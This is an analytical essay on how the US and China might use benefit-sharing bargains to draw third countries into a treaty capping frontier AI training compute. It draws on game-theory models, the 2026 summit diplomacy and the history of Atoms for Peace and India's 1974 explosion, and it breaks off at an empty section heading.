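# Benefit-sharing bargains to draw third countries into a great-power AI treaty

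## What is a benefit-sharing bargain, and why would two AI powers need third countries?

A benefit-sharing bargain is an exchange in which a country accepts limits on a technology and receives access, resources or money in return. Two older treaties contain such exchanges. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in return for promised access to peaceful nuclear technology. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires its members to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and since the early 1990s richer members have paid developing countries to help them comply.

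Some researchers have suggested a similar exchange for AI. Suppose the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, agreed to restrict their most advanced AI. Any other state, or "third country", could then undo the agreement by building what the two powers had given up. To prevent this, the two powers might offer third countries something of value for accepting the same restrictions. No such treaty exists as of December 2026, so the case for it rests on theory, the older treaties and how states behave now.

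### Aid, trade and bargains

In a benefit-sharing bargain, a country gets access to AI's benefits on the condition that it limits its own AI development. Most writing about sharing AI concerns something looser. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider societal benefits. Under that definition, a donor that pays for internet cables and diagnostic software in a poor country is sharing benefits, even if the recipient remains free to train any model it likes. One motive for sharing that the paper lists is that leading states could tie access to compliance with safety protocols, and so give others a reason to join international agreements.

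In ordinary trade, unlike a benefit-sharing bargain, the buyer gives up money. Export licences make trade slightly more like such a bargain because they can attach conditions to the goods. Nvidia's H200, for example, is the company's most advanced AI chip that China may buy, and only under licence, as US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But a licence covers only the goods that cross the border, while a benefit-sharing bargain would cover a country's whole AI programme, including chips bought elsewhere and methods its own researchers invented.

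Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use shared benefits to press weaker ones into policies against their interests. That would be coercion rather than a bargain, because a bargain must meet the participation condition, which is that joining leaves a country at least as well off as staying out.

### What the two powers would limit

Frontier AI limits are agreed restrictions on developing the most capable AI systems. One form is a cap on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, such as multiplications, used to train a model. Researchers count these in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Training means running data through a network and adjusting its billions or trillions of parameters a little at a time. Larger networks and more data require more operations and have generally produced more capable models.

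*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft agreement that would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. By the paper's figures, two models released in 2025 had already exceeded this strict cap, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴.

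Compute suits a treaty because using a lot of it quickly takes many expensive chips, in one place or linked together, and inspectors can look for those. At roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, would need more than sixty years to reach the cap of 10²⁴ operations. A thousand of them would need a little over three weeks. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about four years to reach the cap.

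Compute is only a proxy for capability, which is its weakness as a measure. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous model, so they set their cap low.

### How long a pact of two would last

A limit that binds only two states holds until the next developer catches up. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that favours a halt, roughly estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up "likely in a couple of years". They take the second figure from earlier work, and add that it is unclear how long it would take to get from the current frontier to superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive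 tasks). A developer that caught up would therefore end the two powers' lead but would not necessarily have built superintelligence.

How far should anyone trust "a couple of years"? A simple model shows what the figure depends on. Let *G* be the gap in compute: how many times more computing power went into the best existing model than the chasing country can muster today. Let *c* be the factor by which that country's computing power grows each year, and *k* the factor by which better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability each year. If the two powers stand still, the country draws level after *t* years, where

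*t* = log *G* ÷ log (*c* × *k*).

A country with a hundredth of the effective computing power it needs would catch up in about 2.6 years if it doubled its computing power every year and algorithms improved threefold a year. If export controls kept its stock of chips from growing, it would take about 4.2 years. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, it would take two years even with no new chips. These inputs are illustrative, and the model leaves out talent, data and money. But it shows that controlling chips alone would only delay a determined country, unless algorithms also stopped improving.

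The two powers could control chips more effectively than algorithms. Few firms make advanced chips, so a coalition can track new ones from the factory, and Scher and colleagues base the verification in their draft on this. Algorithms are harder to track because ideas spread through published papers and in people's heads. The draft would also restrict research into better training methods, with interviews and whistleblowers as checks, but a foreign university would find this far more intrusive than an inventory of its hardware. Much of the research that others borrow comes from American and Chinese laboratories, so a pause that covered research would probably slow everyone's algorithmic progress, although some of the researchers whose work it stopped might move to a country outside the agreement.

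The pact could also fail well before a third country caught up. Each power would have to decide, year by year, whether to keep holding back as that country got closer, and each might suspect the other of continuing its work through a friendly government.

### Which third countries matter

The value of a country's restraint to the two powers depends on how much sooner the limits would fail without it. The most valuable by that measure are near-frontier countries, which are third countries with enough chips, money and talent to plausibly train very advanced models within a few years. Dennis and colleagues name France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates as places where companies were pursuing frontier capabilities in January 2025, and which could eventually join the leading group. The list is nearly two years old and appears in a footnote, so it is better evidence of what kind of country belongs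 in this group than of which countries do.

One near-frontier country's signature is worth little by itself. Three such countries might need two, three and five years to catch up with the two powers. If only the fastest signs, the powers gain one year, because the next country still catches up in year three. If the fastest two sign, the powers gain three years. If only the slowest signs, they gain nothing. The benefits the powers could justify offering any one country therefore depend on whether the others sign too.

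Countries that host large data centres matter for a different reason: a firm under a cap at home could do its training there. A host may have no capable AI company and still hold many thousands of chips that foreigners rent. Washington already regards rented chips abroad as a gap in its controls on China. In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, AsiaOne reports. That measure is part of the rivalry between the two powers, but a joint limit would have the same gap. The two powers would mainly need hosts to allow inspections and provide records of who runs what, which is probably easier for a host than abandoning a national programme would be for a near-frontier country.

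Countries that make advanced chips, or the machines for making them, could slow every other third country at once by withholding supplies.

Most states belong to none of these groups and mainly use AI that others build. Their refusal to join would not cause the limits to fail within a few years. They matter as possible future hosts, as routes for smuggled chips, and because a rule that most of the world rejects is harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to bring in nearly all other states through sheer influence, offering security and access to AI infrastructure as encouragement and imposing economic sanctions where that fails. Their forecast is untested, since no such coalition has ever existed.

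The countries with the strongest claim to help are mostly not the ones whose restraint the two powers most need. Two of the three motives for benefit sharing that Dennis and colleagues describe, economic growth and technological self-determination, concern low- and middle-income countries, which they define as those with a national income of $14,005 or less per person in 2023. France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates are all far above that line, so an offer that appeals to poorer countries may not persuade them.

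### What there is to share

Dennis and colleagues divide the possible benefits into development resources, access to AI systems, and financial proceeds. In a bargain, it matters a good deal whether the giver can stop providing a benefit if the other side breaks its word.

| What a country could receive | Example | Can the giver withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Development resources: computing power, data, technical talent, knowledge of training methods | Hours on a foreign computing cluster, for a university building a speech model in a local language | Yes for rented hours; hardly for chips after delivery; no for knowledge |
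| Access to AI systems: applications, programming interfaces, downloadable models | A cut-price connection to an advanced model for a health ministry | Yes for a hosted service; no for a model that the recipient has downloaded |
| Financial proceeds: part of AI companies' profits or of the tax on them | Payments from a global AI development fund | Yes for future payments |

The health ministry's connection is an example of structured access, in which others use a model through a controlled service and never hold the model itself. By contrast, anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Sharing a model this way may be more generous, but once a government has released one, it can no longer make access conditional on anything.

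Sharing development resources raises another problem, because limits on frontier AI restrict computing power and training methods. Money is safer to share, although a government can spend it on chips.

Each of these benefits matters only to the extent that it exceeds a country's outside option, which is what the country could get by refusing. Dennis and colleagues list redundancy among the obstacles to benefit sharing, because markets may spread AI widely without help. When they wrote, people in most countries could already use ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama 3.1. Offering ordinary chatbot access would give a government very little reason to accept restraints if its citizens already have that access on their phones.

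### Where the diplomacy stands

The two powers have not agreed on the limits that such a bargain would extend to other countries, though they discussed AI through much of 2026. After a meeting in Beijing in May, President Trump told reporters that he and President Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). But in September, on the eve of talks in Washington, he said he wanted to leave the matter "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

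The September summit nonetheless produced two small AI arrangements, which both governments published. Item seven of *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, sets up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a bilateral channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) uses almost the same wording but replaces "AI" with "Super Intelligence (SI)", the president's preferred term. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two texts side by side. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each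 side would have to tell the other.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that Trump told NBC afterwards that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but added that "we didn't get into the definition". The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation to suppress the technology. The Chinese state news agency's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, ed., 2026), reports that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep it under human control. It mentions no agreed guardrails, so the only evidence for them so far is Trump's description of the conversation.

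Bessent described the one specific commitment, saying both sides had agreed that a human must be involved before any major military operation. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how this would work. The commitment concerns the use of AI in war and does not limit what either side can build.

Neither the September arrangements nor the Shenzhen understanding limits AI development or binds any third country. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, came closest to a wider scheme in October, when he proposed that China and the United States discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026). He mentioned common prosperity but did not say what other countries would receive for following the rules.

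## When does it pay a country to give up a technology in exchange for access?

The smallest offer that would persuade a country to accept limits depends on what it would lose by accepting, what it could get by refusing, and how much it trusts the giver. Most of the reasoning about this choice comes from economics and game theory.

### The participation condition

A country does at least as well by joining as by staying out if

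*pB* − *C* + *S* ≥ *O* − *P*.

The left side is the value of joining. *B* is the value of the promised access, and *p* is the country's estimate of the chance that the givers keep their promise. *C* is what the country loses through restraint, including any programme it gives up, and *S* is the safety it gains from its own restraint. The right side is the value of refusing, which is the outside option, *O*, minus *P*, the penalty others impose for refusing.

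All of these are measured as changes from the country's current position. The laboratories it already has therefore count once, as a loss in *C*. *O* covers only what the country would add by staying out, such as models it could buy elsewhere or a better model it could train next year.

The chance *p* that the promised access arrives multiplies only the benefit *B*, because a government that closes a laboratory loses *C* either way. The access would also arrive over many years. If the government could quickly reopen the laboratory after a broken promise, it would lose less than *C*.

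### Why the safety that others provide drops out

The condition leaves out what may be the pact's largest benefit, the safety (*R*) that every country enjoys if the two powers hold back. A country that joins gets *pB* − *C* + *S* + *R*, and a country that refuses gets *O* − *P* + *R*, so *R* cancels. A government may believe that the pact protects it from disaster and still do better by staying out. Economists call this the free-rider problem, and climate treaties face it for the same reason.

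A country gets *R* whether or not it joins, but only if the pact survives its refusal. Suppose refusing would cause the pact to collapse with probability *q*. A country that refuses then expects only (1 − *q*)*R*, so joining gains it an extra *qR*. For a country that only uses AI, *q* is close to zero. For the near-frontier country that would catch up first, *q* could be large. But if a second country is also likely to break the pact, the first is less likely to save it by joining, so *q* is smaller.

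*S* can be large enough to make payment unnecessary, at least for a leader. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a fixed rate. The risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium (neither firm would gain by changing course alone), but lasting joint restraint is not. At intermediate risk, both are equilibria. When the risk is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader holds back out of self-interest. Fudenberg and Koh write about companies but think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

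The same model is less encouraging for a country behind the leaders. Only the most advanced developer creates risk in the model, so a follower adds no danger until it catches up, and its *S* is zero until then. Even in the restrained equilibrium, the follower races until it has caught up. *S* would be positive for a follower if a moderately advanced national programme could cause a serious accident by itself.

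Stronger beliefs about risk would not necessarily lead third countries to join either. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that the signatories regard the risk from AI as comparable to that of nuclear war in the 1960s, because states willing to negotiate limits would probably think so. That may be reasonable for the two powers, but a third country could fully share the belief and still leave it to them to limit AI.

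### Two invented countries

This example uses invented numbers in arbitrary units. The user country mainly uses AI that others build. The near-frontier country has its own serious AI programme.

| | User country | Near-frontier country |
|---|---|---|
| Promised access, *B* | 3 | 3 |
| Chance the promise is kept, *p* | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Cost of restraint, *C* | 0.2 | 2 |
| Safety from own restraint, *S* | 0 | 0 |
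| Outside option, *O* | 1.5 | 2 |
| Penalty for refusing, *P* | 0 | 0 |
| Value of joining | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Value of refusing | 1.5 | 2 |
| Does it join? | Yes | No |

The user country joins because it gives up almost nothing, but joining is only slightly better for it than staying out. It would refuse if it thought the chance of delivery was below about 57 per cent, or if cheap open-weight models raised the value of its outside option above 1.9.

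The near-frontier country is far from willing to join. The next table shows how a fully reliable promise, a weaker outside option (perhaps because chipmakers stop selling to it) and a penalty would each affect its decision.

| Change | Value of joining | Value of refusing | Does it join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* rises to 1 | 1 | 2 | No |
| *O* falls to 1 | 0.1 | 1 | No |
| *P* rises to 1 | 0.1 | 1 | No |
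| *p* rises to 1 and *O* falls to 1 | 1 | 1 | Indifferent |
| *p* rises to 1 and *P* rises to 1 | 1 | 1 | Indifferent |
| *O* falls to 1 and *P* rises to 1 | 0.1 | 0 | Yes |

None of these changes is enough alone. In the last row, the country signs only because refusing has become worthless. It ends up with 0.1, whereas staying out was worth 2 before anyone put pressure on it. The inequality holds, but the result looks much like the coercion Dennis and colleagues warn about.

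The powers could also offer more. At *p* = 0.7, the near-frontier country would need access worth about 5.7, nearly double the original offer. Access worth 4 would be enough if it fully trusted the promise. Powers that intend to keep their promise therefore have to promise and deliver more when a country doubts them.

The outside option will also change over time, partly because of what the two powers do. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower six months behind a leader, using illustrative numbers. At the start, 81 per cent of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to borrow and needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, and two years in, the follower could catch up in under six months. An offer that was good enough at signing might not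 be later, so the benefits would have to grow as well.

### What the two powers would pay

A country's restraint must also be worth at least as much to the two powers as the benefits cost them to provide. In the invented example, the user country would accept access worth about 2.4 and the near-frontier country about 5.7. Running an existing model for one more customer costs less than the customer gains, so suppose that each unit of access costs the powers half a unit to supply. The two deals then cost them about 1.2 and 2.9.

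If the user country's restraint is worth 0.1 to the powers and the near-frontier country's is worth 4, the powers should make a deal only with the near-frontier country, even though they must give more to get it. If the near-frontier country's restraint is worth only 2, they should make neither deal. The countries that are easiest to win over may therefore be the ones whose restraint matters least, although the powers might still offer benefits to some of them as possible hosts for data centres.

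Benefit-sharing proposals often do not separate the two cases. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes shared AI resources and technologies as an incentive for states not at the forefront of development, a group that includes both invented countries.

A near-frontier country also needs more monitoring, which makes it more expensive to bring into the agreement. Gan calculates that a follower six months behind the leader but with equal computing power would catch up in 4.4 months rather than 12. Deterring it from secretly breaking the agreement would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. In Gan's model, a voluntary agreement can hold only if that monitoring costs no more than either side gains from cooperating. An agreement with a near-frontier country could fail to meet this condition even after the country had accepted the offer in principle.

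### A model of a leader and a laggard

The participation condition describes a single decision, but the parties to a real bargain would have to keep choosing to honour it. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft released by the Centre for the Governance of AI, models an exchange in which both sides can change their minds in every period. Its title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and its historical case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

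In the model, two states each hold a stock of basic AI knowledge, measured in units. The leader starts at least one unit ahead. Each period then runs as follows.

1. Each state decides whether to do research, at a cost of 1. Research produces a discovery, worth one unit of knowledge, with probability *ν*. With probability *φ* it also causes a failure, such as an accident, which costs each state *λ*.
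2. Both states see what happened. Each discovery that moves the frontier forward has a probability *θ* of being the last step to "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race. Nobody knows beforehand how many steps there are.
3. The state that is ahead decides how much of its extra knowledge to share.

Every unit of knowledge yields a benefit of *α* in each period. If both states have the unit, they split the benefit. If only the leader has it, the leader takes it all. The state that reaches transformative AI first receives *τ* in every later period, and the other loses *κ* in each. Both states discount the future, valuing a benefit one period away at *δ* times the same benefit now.

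Without a deal, the two states usually race, and a laggard that falls too far behind may drop out. Under a deal, the laggard does no research, and the leader hands over one unit of older knowledge each time it makes a discovery, which keeps the gap constant. If the laggard does any research, or the leader makes a discovery and shares nothing, the deal ends and both states permanently return to what they would have done without it. Game theorists call this permanent punishment a grim trigger.

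The laggard accepts that it will lose the race, and in return it gets a stream of knowledge without paying for research. The leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, and both suffer fewer failures because only one of them is experimenting.

Stafford and Trager consider a case where a state that does research makes a discovery in 40 per cent of periods (*ν* = 0.4), and one frontier discovery in ten is decisive (*θ* = 0.1). Failures from a state's research reduce each side's payoff by an average of 0.25 a period (*λφ*), while each unit of knowledge yields 0.9 (*α*). Winning the race adds 1 a period (*τ*) and losing it subtracts 4 (*κ*). With a discount factor, *δ*, of 0.95, receiving 1 in every period for ever is worth 20 today. Winning rather than losing is worth 5 a period, and therefore 100 at the moment of the breakthrough, whereas doing research subtracts 1 a period.

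| Gap between the states | Would the laggard stop research? | Would the leader share? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | Race |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Deal |
| 3 or more | Yes | No | Race |

When the gap is 1, the laggard's chance of overtaking the leader is too good to give up. When the gap is 3 or more, the leader is confident enough of winning that it prefers to keep its discoveries to itself. For each unit it shares, the leader loses half of that unit's benefit, or 0.45 in every later period.

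When Stafford and Trager reduce the cost of losing, *κ*, from 4 to 1, no gap between leader and laggard produces a deal. The laggard would accept one whatever the gap, but the leader has less to fear from a race and will not make concessions to avoid it. Counterintuitively, higher stakes make a deal possible here.

These numbers are illustrative, not measurements of any real country, and other values change the pattern. If basic knowledge is worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up the technology even if it gets nothing in return. If basic knowledge is worth a lot, no deal is possible, however far behind the laggard is. More generally, either side can prevent a deal, because a close rival will not give up its chance of winning and the leader will not offer a distant rival anything for doing so.

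### Why sharing technology can hold where cash unravels

Stafford and Trager also let the leader pay the laggard in money. A single large payment fails because the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Regular payments can also fail.

While the leader pays, it continues its research and the laggard does none, so the gap widens with each discovery. Eventually the laggard is so far behind that it would not race even without the payments, and the leader stops them. Because the laggard expects this, one discovery earlier it would rather start racing while it still has a chance. The leader expects that too, so it sees no reason to pay even at that stage. The same reasoning applies at each earlier discovery, so the two states never make the deal.

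Sharing technology avoids this because the gap between the leader and the laggard stays constant. The laggard can always return to the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep its word. In the model, *p* therefore depends on the laggard's continuing ability to compete, whereas in the participation condition it is just a number that the country believes.

Cash deals fail when discoveries come quickly and transformative AI is a long way off. When discoveries are rare, however, even a leader one step from stopping its payments will probably keep making them for a long time, and the laggard may be content to take them. For some parameter values, only a cash deal works.

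A hosted AI service would probably work more like cash than like shared technology. Stafford and Trager mention in passing that a leader could let the laggard use a system without revealing how it works. The laggard would then learn little that would help it compete, and its threat to race would weaken as the leader advanced. Hosted access gives less away and is easier to withdraw, but for the same reasons it doesn't preserve the threat to race that sustains a technology-sharing deal.

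The bargain can work without perfect monitoring. In one extension of the model, the laggard can do research in secret. For some parameter values it would cheat, so the leader never shares anything. For others it gains nothing by cheating, for instance because transformative AI is many periods away or failures are very damaging. In another extension, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader hands over one unit on a fixed schedule. This can also work, but bad luck may end it. If the leader discovers nothing for long enough, it has nothing left to share, and the laggard cannot tell this from cheating.

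### How well the model fits a pact between two powers

In the model, the leader carries on to transformative AI. Under a pact between the United States and China to limit frontier AI, the leaders would stop as well, and nobody would reach transformative AI while the pact held. A third country would therefore give up less by joining.

In the model, cash deals break down because the leader pulls further ahead. If the two powers had frozen their most advanced work, the gap would not widen in that way, and a third country could keep its threat to race without receiving any knowledge. Money might then last longer as payment than the model suggests. Technology might last less well, because leaders that have slowed their research make fewer discoveries to hand over. These are inferences from the model's logic rather than results, since Stafford and Trager do not model limits on the leader.

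The model also has only one supplier. If the United States cut off a third country for breaking its promise, China could supply that country instead, so the punishment would work only if both cut it off. A capable company in another country, or a good open-weight AI model, would also weaken the punishment.

With more than two players, the grim trigger becomes hard to believe. If one of ten signatories secretly trained a forbidden AI model, the two powers would more likely withdraw benefits from that country alone than abandon their own limits. Abandoning the limits would punish the nine signatories that had complied and bring back the danger the pact was meant to prevent. But withdrawing benefits from one country is a weaker threat than the one that sustains the deal in the game-theoretic model.

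The laggards would also not all be equally far behind. Knowledge that keeps one country two steps back might bring another within one step, and recipients could pass on what they had learned. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that more states add complexity, but believe that the same basic problems appear in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they treat as a bargain between two groups. This is plausible for the exchange but less so for the punishment, because a group cannot return to racing as a single state can.

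### When sharing makes a race more dangerous

A companion paper, also a preliminary draft, gives a reason to be careful about sharing at all. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that have made no promises to each other. In each period, a state can deploy a powerful technology immediately or wait until it understands the technology better. Deploying early improves its chance of winning but may cause a disaster that harms both states. "Enmity" measures how bad losing is for a state, on a scale where the harm from a disaster is set at 1.

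The effect of helping a laggard catch up depends on enmity and on how well the laggard's existing technology works. If either is low, the laggard waits while behind and deploys once it catches up, so help makes a disaster more likely. If both are high, the laggard gambles while behind, and help makes it more cautious. The main result depends on the product of the two quantities. A tie is safer than a gap when the product is above a certain threshold, and a gap is safer when the product falls in a band below that threshold.

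Stafford and colleagues suggest that Britain would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to catch up with the United States on a new weapon, while Russia might. Several of the likely near-frontier countries are on good terms with at least one of the two powers, so they look more like Britain, and sharing knowledge with a country in Britain's position adds to the danger.

Sharing safety research can also backfire if it makes a technology just safe enough that states choose to use it. In one example with low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version when each attempt carries less than about a 17 per cent risk of disaster. Just above that level the laggard holds back, so the overall risk is lower. A safety improvement that cut the risk per attempt from slightly above 17 per cent to slightly below would therefore make a disaster more likely, though a larger improvement could still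 make one less likely.

This shows what could happen if the laggard in *The IAEA Solution*'s bargain kept the knowledge but broke its promise to give up research. It does not refute the bargain itself, in which the laggard honors that promise and the gap stays the same. It is also relevant to unconditional sharing, which requires no restraint.

### Paying countries to hold out

Offers to reluctant countries can also change the behaviour of willing ones. Hoel and Schneider (1997), in *Incentives to Participate in an International Environmental Agreement*, studied this for pollution that crosses borders. In their model, each country decides whether to sign an agreement, and those that sign choose their emissions jointly, for the good of the group. Those that stay out suffer harm, such as a damaged reputation or lost trade, which grows as more countries sign. An agreement is stable if no signatory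 would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

Hoel and Schneider then let the signatories pay outsiders to reduce their emissions. This would help everyone if the group of signatories stayed fixed, but some countries that would otherwise have signed now prefer to wait for payment. A signatory has to cut its own emissions and help fund the payments, while an outsider receives full compensation for whatever it cuts.

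| Countries in the example | Sign if there are no payments | Sign if outsiders can expect payment |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 9 | 6 |
| 20 | 14 | 3 |
| 100 | 54 | 3 |

Payments can also harm the environment. In a version with 100 countries where the best outcome for the world would reduce total emissions from 100 to 40, the agreement without payments reduces them to about 82, and the agreement with payments only to about 98. Hoel and Schneider caution against drawing policy directly from their example, which covers a single round of decisions. They expect repetition to increase cooperation but doubt that it would reverse the main result.

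The result does not carry over directly to an AI bargain, because these payments go to countries that do not sign, whereas an AI bargain would pay countries that do. Countries could still be tempted to hold out during the negotiations. In the invented example, the near-frontier country receives more than twice as much as the user country because it has a programme to give up. Other governments would notice this, and some might start a programme, or exaggerate one, to be offered more.

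The powers could avoid this by offering every country the same terms, but they would have to provide much more access. With nine user countries and one near-frontier country, separate deals would require access worth about 28 in total. Giving all ten what the near-frontier country needs would require about 57.

Other work on environmental treaties is more hopeful about payments, but only if someone is reliably willing to pay. Carraro and Siniscalco (*Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment*, 1993) found that stable agreements tend to include only some of the negotiating countries. Transfers financed by the signatories can attract more, possibly all, but only with some form of commitment. Petrakis and Xepapadeas (*Environmental Consciousness and Moral Hazard in International Agreements to Protect the Environment*) examined a case closer to the AI one, in which a committed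 group that cares more about the problem pays a group that cares less, and worked out when the two can form a stable coalition.

Finus (2004), in *Modesty pays*, objected that such results follow almost trivially from assuming the commitment, because countries that will cooperate whatever their incentives can pay others to join. The objection applies with some force to the United States and China. Each would be tempted to leave the pact, so a third country deciding whether to give up its programme would have to judge whether they would still be paying in ten years.

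An AI pact has one advantage over a climate treaty: it needs restraint from fewer countries. Carraro, in *Beyond Kyoto*, concluded that a climate agreement signed by every country is quite unlikely even with transfers. In Hoel and Schneider's example, all countries sign in groups of up to eight, whether or not payments are available, and the incentive to hold out becomes severe only as the numbers grow. The example assumes that countries differ only in the cost of staying out, which isn't true of real near-frontier countries, but the comparison still favours negotiating with a small group first.

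## What did Atoms for Peace share, and did sharing spread the bomb?

The game-theoretic models show when sharing a technology could be worthwhile, but they contain no evidence about what recipients do with it. The longest record of that comes from nuclear energy, which the United States began to share in the 1950s under a programme called Atoms for Peace, more than a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

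### From a uranium bank to bilateral deals

In his *Atoms for Peace Speech* to the United Nations General Assembly on 8 December 1953, US President Eisenhower (1953) proposed that nuclear states hand over uranium and other nuclear material to a new international agency. The agency would share it with other countries for farming, medicine and electricity, according to the US Department of Energy's *December 1953* (1993). Material held by the agency would be unavailable for weapons, so the plan also promised a little disarmament.

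The store never became important. In 1954 Congress changed US law to let Washington share nuclear technology through agreements with individual countries. Turkey signed the first in 1955, and within a few years the United States had dozens. Canada, Britain, France and the Soviet Union made deals of their own. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear technology and check that its own help was not used for military purposes. But most reactors and fuel still went directly from one government to another.

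A typical recipient got a small research reactor, which produces neutrons for experiments and medical isotopes rather than electricity. The United States would pay up to $350,000 towards the reactor, supply enriched uranium to fuel it and train the recipient's scientists at American laboratories. In return, the recipient promised to use this help only for peaceful purposes, and usually accepted safeguards, which are inspections and accounting used to check whether a country keeps that promise.

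The safeguards covered only what the supplier had provided. A country could build a second reactor on its own and keep inspectors out of it, and it did not have to renounce nuclear weapons. These agreements were looser than a benefit-sharing bargain, which limits a country's whole programme. The cost of restraint (*C* in the participation condition) was close to zero, which helps explain why so many governments signed.

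How much a research reactor helps a country towards a bomb depends on what else the country has. A bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, from under 1 per cent to, typically, about 90 per cent. Plutonium forms inside any reactor that runs on uranium, but a reprocessing plant must chemically separate it from the spent fuel before it can be used in a weapon. Enrichment and reprocessing are the hard steps, and a small research reactor provides neither.

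Israel's case shows that a promise about one reactor could achieve little. The United States supplied a small research reactor at Nahal Soreq under Atoms for Peace. According to *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009), Israel's nuclear programme in 1958 consisted of that reactor and an atomic energy commission. France then built Israel a much larger reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona, and gave it a weapon design. By 1967 Israel could assemble its first weapon without having needed the American reactor.

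### India's peaceful explosion

India did use a reactor that it had received for peaceful purposes. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply a 40-megawatt research reactor as foreign aid, and the United States sold India the heavy water for it. The reactor was named CIRUS, for Canada, India, Reactor and United States. Heavy water lets a reactor run on natural uranium, so India could make its own fuel instead of depending on imported enriched uranium.

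India assured Canada that it would use the reactor and its products only for peaceful purposes, and the American contract for the heavy water contained similar language. Neither supplier obtained a right to inspect, and the IAEA did not yet exist.

CIRUS started up in 1960. It was large for a research reactor and could produce enough plutonium for at least one bomb a year. By 1964 India had also built a reprocessing plant at Trombay, near Bombay. From then on it could make weapons material without outside help. In 1971 Canadian Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau warned India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, that an explosion using Canadian-supplied material would make Canada reconsider its nuclear cooperation.

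On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device containing plutonium from CIRUS. The Indian government called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and denied breaking any promise. That position was more plausible than it sounds now, because the United States and the Soviet Union had both spent years studying nuclear explosions as a way to dig canals and release natural gas, and the 1956 assurance did not define "peaceful".

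Canada suspended its nuclear aid within days and ended it in 1976. The United States reacted more mildly and kept supplying enriched uranium to India's power station at Tarapur for several years. After a change in US law blocked further deliveries, France took over in 1982. A recipient that could choose between suppliers had little to fear from losing one, even after an open breach.

The suppliers responded by jointly adopting stricter rules, none of which India's reactor would have met. From 1975 the main exporters met in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and in 1978 they published guidelines that required recipients to rule out any nuclear explosive, whatever its purpose. The guidelines also called for restraint in exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology. That same year, the United States made its nuclear exports conditional on safeguards at all of a recipient's nuclear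 facilities, including those the recipient had built itself. The other suppliers adopted that condition only in 1992 (Miller 2017, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*).

India would probably have got the bomb without CIRUS, the reactor Canada gave it, but the gift seems to have saved it years of work. India had capable scientists and its own uranium, and in 1985 it started up a larger plutonium-producing reactor of its own design.

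### Two thousand agreements

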